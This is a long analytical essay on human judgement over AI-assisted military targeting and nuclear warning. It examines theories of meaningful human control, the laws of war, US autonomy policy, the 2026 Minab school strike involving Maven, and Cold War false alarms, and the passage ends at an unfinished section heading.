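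An officer who has 20 seconds to read a complete file is not much better off than one with no file. Experience can make up for some of the missing time, as it did for Michael Riley on HMS Gloucester, and so can decisions made in advance. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) calls the scarcity of time "induced" when superiors create it by pressing people to keep pace with software. A command can remove induced scarcity by slowing down.

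Operators who lack competence may have the facts but understand little of what they mean. A casualty estimate of "0 to 4" will mislead a newcomer who doesn't know that it assumes all the building's residents are out at work. A human still makes the decision, but it is closer to a guess than to an informed judgement.

A commander who doesn't know the alternatives to a strike can judge whether it is acceptable, but has little basis for judging whether it is necessary. A list of proposed strikes doesn't include alternatives such as watching a building for another day.

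The power to refuse is the hardest part to assess. Suppose an officer thinks carefully and approves a strike, unaware that a superior would have overruled any refusal. The officer could not have changed the outcome, but still seems responsible for the approval. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases of this kind in 1969 to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have avoided it. If he is right, an officer can exercise judgement without any real power to refuse. But that judgement would not protect anyone, because the strike would go ahead regardless.

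Officers may have the formal power to refuse a recommendation but strong reasons not to use it. The targeting software used in Gaza reportedly raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source on the software: "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". They add that an operator who wrongly overrides the software will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the software.

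### Three accounts of meaningful human control

Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in the debate about autonomous weapons. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision support systems. Theorists disagree about what makes control meaningful, and their disagreements matter for anyone who approves a ranked list.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three elements of such control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful; and the weapon is properly designed and tested, and used by trained people. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that ordinary, long-accepted weapons would fail it.

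The computer scientist Noel Sharkey is more concerned with how the operator thinks. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016) he describes five levels of human supervision:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
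5. Software selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the second possibly acceptable if the person really deliberates. He rejects the other three. He bases his objection to the third on the psychological distinction between deliberate reasoning, which is slow and takes effort, and automatic reasoning, which is fast and needs little attention. Automatic reasoning tends to suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, favour existing beliefs, and ignore evidence that isn't in view. A person who only has to approve a proposal can easily slip into automatic reasoning. Amoroso and colleagues make a similar argument about Gaza, where the software's list was in plain view and reasons to reject an entry took effort to find.

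In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for the whole system of people and machines. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. If a family moves into a building, for example, the building should drop off the target list. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one who approves each strike.

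Two officers who approve the same ranked list would get quite different verdicts:

| | Studies a full file on each target, then approves or refuses the software's proposal | Approves the list unread, but the software is sound and the commander who set it up understands it |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Control is meaningful | It is not, because the officer's decision is uninformed |
| Sharkey | Probably not, because the software has already chosen | It is not |
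| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | It is, if the system responds to the right reasons | It may be, through the commander |

Sharkey seems too strict about the first officer. The West Point cadets usually resisted wrong AI advice, so a trained person doesn't necessarily defer. But the cadets had no queue of cases, and a ranking makes it tempting to work down from the top. An officer using the same screen can be at Sharkey's second level in the morning, when there is time to compare entries, and at the third by evening.

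Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good case that a human can be in control of the second officer's list. But that human is the commander who set up the software, and the second officer's signature adds nothing. A command that relies on this arrangement has no grounds for presenting the signature as a separate check. The command also has to show that the software responds to the right reasons in untested situations, which is difficult in a war.

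### What the law demands

The laws of war don't mention meaningful human control, but several of their rules require someone to make the judgements that such control is meant to protect. Distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

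Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, turns these principles into duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to limit harm to civilians. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

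These duties overlap heavily with the parts of informed judgement. Verifying a target requires facts and some idea of their reliability. Picking the least dangerous target requires knowing the alternatives, and the duty to cancel an attack requires the power to stop it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but states widely accept its core rules on precautions as customary law, which binds all three anyway.

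How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it took the word to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The law therefore requires much less checking from a crew under missile attack than from a staff choosing buildings to strike. Military considerations count, but a command that says longer checks weren't feasible because its plan required a thousand strikes that day has a weak case if it chose the pace and could have struck fewer targets without much loss.

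Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice in Gaza broke the duty to take precautions. If the officers' account of 20-second checks is accurate, that conclusion is hard to dispute. They also argue that accepting an error rate of about 10 per cent meant accepting the virtual certainty of hitting people whom the army had no right to attack. As it stands, this second argument would rule out any method that an army uses thousands of times, including careful human analysis, because some errors are virtually certain. The law sets no permitted error rate, so the stronger complaint is that officers knew that errors were occurring and didn't do what they could to find them.

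The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned a report on decision support systems from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and published its own observations alongside it. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC maintains that humans must make the legal determinations, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm would be excessive. They may use software to inform themselves, and the ICRC accepts that it can help them meet their duty to assess the available information. But relying only on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy that duty.

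The ICRC's view carries weight but doesn't bind states, and the treaty doesn't specify how much thought a determination needs. The view is most persuasive on proportionality. Software can estimate that a strike will kill between two and five civilians, but whether that is excessive depends on how much the military advantage is worth, which software can't measure. On verification, a good sensor may well outperform a person. For both, the ICRC advises that users should be able to understand and challenge outputs, check them against another source, and have enough time to deliberate. It notes that the US Army has recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

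### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

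Allies have much the same problem. Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to a comparison on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that defends a ship needs different supervision from a bomber. But a standard that never states what is inappropriate gives an overloaded officer no grounds for demanding more time.

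To make informed decisions possible, the directive requires a weapon's controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements help an operator understand the weapon, but they don't concern the target. Another clause comes closer to doing so by requiring data sources that the relevant personnel can inspect and explain. An operator could still have controls that meet every requirement and not know that the target's record is ten years old.

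The directive also has a large gap in coverage. It expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which seems to leave out software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This broader definition would fit programs such as Maven, where the important choices may come long before anyone fires. But it would also add to the existing confusion, since people already disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

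The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision might reduce testing or curtail commanders' ability to exercise judgement. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he also asked about the use of targeting recommendations from decision support systems. The deadline passed on 3 September. *DoW Issuances*, the Pentagon's official list of directives, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new one since.

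Congress may require the department by law to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the wording is in a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. This is stronger than requiring a design that allows people to exercise judgement, because an officer who approves everything unread exercises none, even if the system allows it. The draft would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would help investigators see what an approver could have known. The House version is less specific, and Liang thought the Senate text's path through Congress was uncertain.

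Written rules may not be enough. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's existing guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### Why a computer's summary should be worse than a briefing

Leaders have always based decisions on briefings that other people wrote. A general in the Second World War might approve a bombing plan after reading a few typed pages, without seeing a single photograph, and nobody doubts that the general exercised human judgement. A leader who reads a machine's summary with the same content and accuracy knows just as much, so it would be odd to deny that the resulting decision is also a human judgement.

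The objection is even stronger because human briefings can be very bad. Staff officers get tired, protect their careers and tell superiors what they want to hear. Nobody can run the same officer through ten thousand test cases to measure an error rate, as a developer can with software. The crew of the Vincennes passed a false report up the chain of command while the ship's computer had the correct altitude.

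Several human sources can agree and still be wrong. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon through a long firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the platoon and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions, but thinks software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

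A human staff has the advantage that a commander can question it when there is time. An officer who says that a warehouse is military can explain how they know, and may admit under questioning that the photograph is old. But software can increasingly answer questions too, and can cite the report behind each claim for the commander to open. Human explanations also aren't always accurate. Riley couldn't explain how he had recognised the missile, and the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often give confident but mistaken accounts of why they made a choice. A language model can likewise give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. A citation is more useful than either kind of explanation because the commander can check it, although it won't help them find a contrary report that the software never mentioned.

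Another reply is that a staff draws on separate sources. If three sources each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly reporting an enemy, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the second and third repeat the first, the figure is 20 per cent. Human sources are less independent than they look. Ramos's probably fell between these two cases, since the intercepts had led his men to expect the enemy they were watching for.

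Software may well be more prone than human analysts to repeating the same error. A hundred analysts who each misjudge one building in twenty will tend to misjudge different ones, and a colleague may catch the mistake. Software with the same error rate may misjudge every clinic in a former barracks, at every headquarters that uses it. Asking the program to check itself doesn't help much if it consults the same records. Such errors are easier to correct once found, because one fix applies everywhere, but until then a fast campaign can repeat them many times. This seems the best reason to treat a computer's summary differently from a human briefing, and it supports the ICRC's advice to check outputs against another source.

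The last reply is that a staff officer answers for the work. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Software can't take responsibility or lose its job, so it lacks that reason to be careful. But being answerable didn't improve Ramos's information, and fear of blame can make people defer to a machine when they should overrule it. Someone can also answer for a computer's summary, such as the officer who approved the system for use or the one responsible for keeping its records current. A computer can write the summary, provided that a person is responsible for its quality and has the power to withdraw it.

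A decision based on a software summary is as much a human judgement as one based on a good briefing if the software can answer questions truthfully, cite its sources and draw on separate evidence, and if a named person is accountable for it. The commander would still need time to ask questions. A commander who gets a case every 86 seconds, and takes 30 seconds to ask a question and read the answer, can ask two questions and has 26 seconds left to decide.

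Some human briefings fail the same standard. The admiral who agreed that the Vincennes could engage had no evidence independent of the ship's mistaken identification of the aircraft.

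## The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of Operation Epic Fury, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while classes were in session. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

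YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that two munitions hit the school a short time apart. The first hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved, and killed many of them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, counts three missiles and argues that investigators must establish whether anyone reassessed the target after the first one. A reassessment seems unlikely, given how little time passed between the hits.

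The target at Minab was a building that had been a school for about ten years, and no apparent incoming missile forced a quick decision. The Patriot crews of 2003, by contrast, had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at them.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security describes a new fence, three new entrances for the public, blue and pink walls, and a sports field marked out on the asphalt. The watchtowers had gone. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

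An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst recorded them in a tool that had no link to the military's official target database, so the note never reached commanders. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

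| When | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2013 | A building inside the naval base | A military facility |
| 2013–2016 | A fence, public entrances and a sports field appear | The same label |
| 2019 | A school | The same label, and an analyst's note in a separate tool |
| February 2026 | A school, with classes in session | The same label, and warnings that data on Iranian targets were out of date |

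The military's preliminary inquiry found that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Human Rights Watch cites the New York Times for this finding.

The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the sports field, contradicting the even older label. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, suggests that nobody noticed because the changes were subtle, and reviewers who didn't compare the image with an earlier one had little reason to doubt the label. Even painted walls and a sports field may be easy to overlook from above if the entry already identifies the site as a naval base.

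At least three further checks might have caught the error shortly before the war. The first was a set of warnings in the databases. Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of these people said the commanders did it for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

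The second was target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure.

The third was an assessment by specialists in preventing civilian harm. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, they did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. At half an hour per target, reviewing the first day's thousand targets would have taken nine people about 56 hours each, or 40 people 12.5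 hours each, even if they had done no other work. Current and former staff of the civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian casualties in Iran.

### Human error or too much trust in Maven

Many people blamed AI in the first days after the strike, partly because they had just learned that US forces used Claude in the raid on Venezuela. Albergotti's article in Semafor on 18 March blamed people instead. Former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign described a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, which Central Command maintained and military lawyers scrutinised. Human reviewers would normally recheck the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On this account, analysts missed the changes in the imagery and the public information about the school, or failed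 to enter that information in the database. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not buildings already on a list.

Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the existing system. A closer look at the imagery or an internet search might have prevented the strike. His argument is plausible if someone has told the software to search, but software that reads only the target database would find the same wrong label.

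In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, citing people involved in the military's internal review. They said Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, based on records that still labelled it an IRGC facility. Some Central Command personnel trusted the system's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare a proposed target list from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes.

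Both accounts say that the label was out of date, that nobody had corrected it, and that people made the final decision. They disagree about whether Maven affected how carefully those people checked. Bloomberg's September sources were probably better placed to know, because the March account appeared less than three weeks after the strike and much of it describes how the military normally handles such targets. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous too, and people involved in a review may prefer some explanations to others.

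Human analysts had assigned the wrong label years before the Pentagon set up Project Maven, but Maven may have made it more convincing. Just Security suggests that such a system could have given the old error a "false aura of analytical confidence". An officer who sees a site on a new list of recommendations may assume that the software used recent evidence, even if it only copied an old entry. To show that this happened, investigators would need to find that officers checked Maven's recommendations less carefully than they would have checked the same entries on an ordinary list.

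CNN's sources blame haste, while Bloomberg's blame excessive trust. Both may be right, since CNN's account concerns senior commanders and Bloomberg's concerns "some" personnel. Officers who trust a recommendation too much need to see where it came from, but commanders who go ahead despite knowing that the data are old need either more time or a rule that stops them.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account also describes Maven as informing a human decision, and Pentagon officials insist that the system doesn't select targets independently. How much the people who approved the strike knew is still disputed. If CNN's account is right, the commanders exercised real judgement when they chose to bypass the warnings. They lacked the crucial fact about the building, but they had reason to know that their information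 was unreliable.

### Whether a slower review would have caught the error

More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look outside the database, because rereading the entry would have shown them the same label. Reviewers had looked at the building several times over the years, presumably without the pressure of a war, and left the entry unchanged. Just Security likewise points out that a lawyer who relied on the DIA's classification during the legal review would not have discovered that it was wrong. When analysts, lawyers and software all consult the same record, their checks are not independent.

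The United States made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later testified that this was the only strike his agency had organised in that campaign. So this kind of error can happen without AI or a long queue of targets.

A short search outside the database might well have been enough to identify the school. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that Iranian business listings showed it. If checking a site against current maps, listings and a recent satellite image takes five minutes, checking a thousand sites would take 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of ten analysts. Central Command had much of its list before the war, so it could have done this without delaying the campaign by a day.

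This makes it hard to blame decision density alone. Density was very high on the first day, but the people who set the date and the length of the list had created it, and they could have started checking earlier. A shortage of trained staff may have made things worse. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for such jobs. He also said that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

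Leaving one doubtful building off a list of a thousand would have barely weakened the attack, although commanders have reason to strike many targets in the first hours of a war, before the enemy can disperse or hide. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, commanders may have hurried partly because they measured success by the number of strikes.

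### Whether the date and the note would have stopped it

Central Command might have kept the same pace but shown each approver the age of the record and the analyst's note from 2019. The reported warnings suggest that showing the record's age might not have helped much, since commanders could apparently find out that their data were old and they approved the strikes anyway.

A warning about old imagery is easy to dismiss when it appears on many targets. In the earlier example of a thousand sites, 200 would carry the warning, and about 180 of those warnings would be false alarms. A hurried commander might reasonably think that any given warning was probably unimportant, and still approve about 20 wrong targets by ignoring all 200. The warnings would be more useful if analysts checked the flagged sites in response than if the commander were only told to be careful.

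The analyst's note would probably have been harder to ignore, because it concerned this specific building. A note that called the building a school should have stopped almost anyone, but if the note only recorded new walls and entrances, a busy officer could have taken them for ordinary construction on a naval base. Even then, it would have given the officer a reason to open the imagery and look for the school.

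The note therefore seems the stronger evidence that better summaries could save lives. Someone had done the difficult work of noticing the change seven years before the strike, but the conclusion went into a system that the approvers didn't use. Linking the two systems would have taken no extra time from anyone on the day. Sites that no analyst had examined would still have needed new checks.

### The UN mission's finding

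The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its conclusions in September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and, on the same day, on a sports complex in Lamerd. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by the attack on the base. An attack with a precisely aimed missile can still be indiscriminate in law, because the term covers attacks not directed at a specific military objective.

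The mission considered the failure to update the intelligence worse than negligence. It concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, striking while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). It also found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

Reuters reported that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and didn't verify this well enough. The reports about the database instead describe a fixed target with an old label. Both accounts could be true if the intelligence about the commander raised the priority of a site already on the list. If so, part of the intelligence behind the strike was recent, and the outdated label would be a less complete explanation for the strike.

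The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which isn't legally binding. Just Security's more cautious analysis concludes that the failure to verify the target broke the duty of precaution, but that a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge. An error caused by outdated records would fall well short of that standard. Commanders might still be responsible if they had consciously disregarded clear information about a violation, but the analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned them about the misclassification.

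CNN reported warnings to commanders that the data were old, but those warnings did not identify this building as a school. They support the mission's finding that the United States knew of a risk, but they don't show that anyone knew the target was civilian. Just Security describes a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, because prosecutors would need to prove only that someone knew, or should have known, of a duty and neglected it.

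### Changes to targeting and the unpublished investigation

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the main ones. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian or military use. The military now uses more publicly available information in targeting and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

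These changes address the right problem. A check against public sources would probably have found the Minab school, and it adds a source that doesn't depend on the DIA's label. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases, so other programs that use them will keep showing a wrong label until a person changes it. The new flags may also fail as the old warnings did if commanders can bypass them when short of time. Requiring someone to resolve each flag before a strike would prevent that but cause some delay.

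The military has been slower to explain what went wrong. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment had indicated within a week of the strike that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. That stage had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. A general from outside Central Command led this investigation and submitted its findings to the command in April.

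Central Command then let only a handful of officers read what service members had told the investigators. Cohen's sources pointed out that commanders still ordering strikes on Iran could have used these accounts to avoid repeating the mistake. An investigation is also one of the few ways approvers can learn that they were wrong.

In July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary to give a release date by the 26th, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither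 published the findings nor announced when it would.

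## Nuclear warning and decisions made in minutes

The officers who approved the strike on Minab could have checked the building in the weeks before the war. A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has only one decision to make, but must make it within minutes, having seen less of the evidence than almost anyone else involved.

### From launch to decision

Russian long-range missiles take just under half an hour to reach the United States. They could destroy American missiles in fixed silos, so the US military keeps the option of firing those missiles before the warheads land, which it calls launch under attack. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs a timeline of how this would work. The timeline is not an official document, and Blair, a former missile launch officer, was a critic of the policy.

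| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and alerts the warning centres |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence that this is an attack: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff alert the president and call the advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
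| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles, and computers update the likely targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses a response and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles fire |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

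Satellites sense the heat of a missile's rocket engine, while radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland track the missile later in its flight (Cortino and Murphy, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, 2026). The warning system uses both because they rely on different physical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Something that fools a heat sensor is therefore unlikely to fool a radar as well.

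In Blair's timeline, however, the president's briefing comes before the radar results arrive. The president would start deliberating on satellite evidence alone and might not hear until minute 15 that the radars had detected nothing, which would leave two minutes to reconsider.

Estimates of the time for deliberation vary with how long the other steps take. Blair's timeline allows seven minutes. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* cites an estimate of at most twelve minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three at best. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes, before the president in Blair's timeline would have made a decision.

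### What the president sees and hears

Warning teams first summarize the evidence as a single grade of confidence, which they must give about three minutes after the satellite's first detection. The head of Strategic Command then describes the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly civilian deaths in Russia, and recommends a response. A military aide carries the war plans in a briefcase known as the football. Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that the plans include one page showing the main options graphically, and that the briefing may take as little as 30 seconds in some high-threat situations.

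According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers should join the call. But in exercises and real incidents, word often did not reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined. Advisers who did join would only listen unless the president asked for their views.

Raw sensor data takes an expert to interpret, so it makes sense to spare the president from it. But this leaves the president with full authority to decide and very little of what informed judgement requires. A page of strike options also contains no argument for waiting. Blair describes military procedure as "jamming" the president, or pressing for quick approval of retaliation. The retired general Michael Hayden, quoted in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, said of the system, "It is not designed to debate the decision."

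Blair reports that even the closest calls of the Cold War never reached an American president. But in the decade or so before 2018, staff notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times because missile launches were increasing. In January 1995, Russian radar picked up a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase for ordering a nuclear strike.

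### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon, and the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces showed a large Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on alert. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president aboard. Staff contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected a launch. The alert lasted about six minutes. Data from a training exercise, usually described as a training tape, had got into the live warning system.

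The second alarm came in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater described it that October in a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee. A screen at the bomber headquarters in Nebraska showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers called NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed submarine launches. The mismatch between the command centres made an attack hard to believe, and the officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. If the missiles first reported had been real, they might have landed within a quarter of an hour.

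A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false warning. NORAD's equipment tested the line by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 times in 18 months when officers had to evaluate whether a warning might be a real attack.

In both cases the error arose between the sensors and the screens, so having two kinds of sensor did not prevent it. The officers found it because they could ask the people who ran the sensors instead of relying on the summary.

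Stanislav Petrov had no such check on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre when its computer reported one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles at that distance. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that Petrov thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and later told the Washington Post that he had decided within about five minutes. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust.

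Petrov had two good reasons for his decision, so it was more than the guess based on gut instinct that Kania describes. But those reasons weren't conclusive, and Petrov later put his odds of being right at no better than even. It also isn't certain that he prevented a war, though people often say he did. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would have wanted further confirmation before launching.

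### What an alarm means

How much an alarm should worry people depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and on any occasion without an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. All the numbers in this example are invented. If p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, the chance after it is:

P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

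The table applies this to ten million occasions on which the system might raise an alarm.

| | Calm period (p = 1 in 100,000) | Crisis (p = 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 100 | 100,000 |
| Real attacks that set off the alarm | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Chance that an alarm means an attack | about 1% | about 91% |

The screen looks the same in both columns. The columns differ in what people know about the world outside the warning centre, and software that receives only sensor data has no access to that knowledge.

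A second sensor can change the probability of an attack as much as a crisis does. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, the probability of an attack is about 91 per cent when both sensors raise an alarm in the calm period. In the crisis, the probability falls from 91 per cent to about 9 if the second sensor detects nothing when it should have picked up any missiles. It therefore matters a great deal that a president might start deliberating before the radars report.

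The 91 per cent figure also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays the same in a crisis. Increased missile movements and nervous operators could easily raise it. If it rose to 1 in 100, an alarm during the crisis would mean an attack only half the time. Nobody knows the true value of p either, so a president and a general who trust the same sensors completely can still disagree about whether an attack is under way.

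What operators know beyond their sensor data has calmed them in some cases and misled them in others. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack, and NORAD's officers had an extra reason for doubt because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew, expecting American retaliation for Iran's missile strike a few hours earlier, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. A computer might have checked civil flight information in time to correct the mistake.

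### Whether AI would buy time

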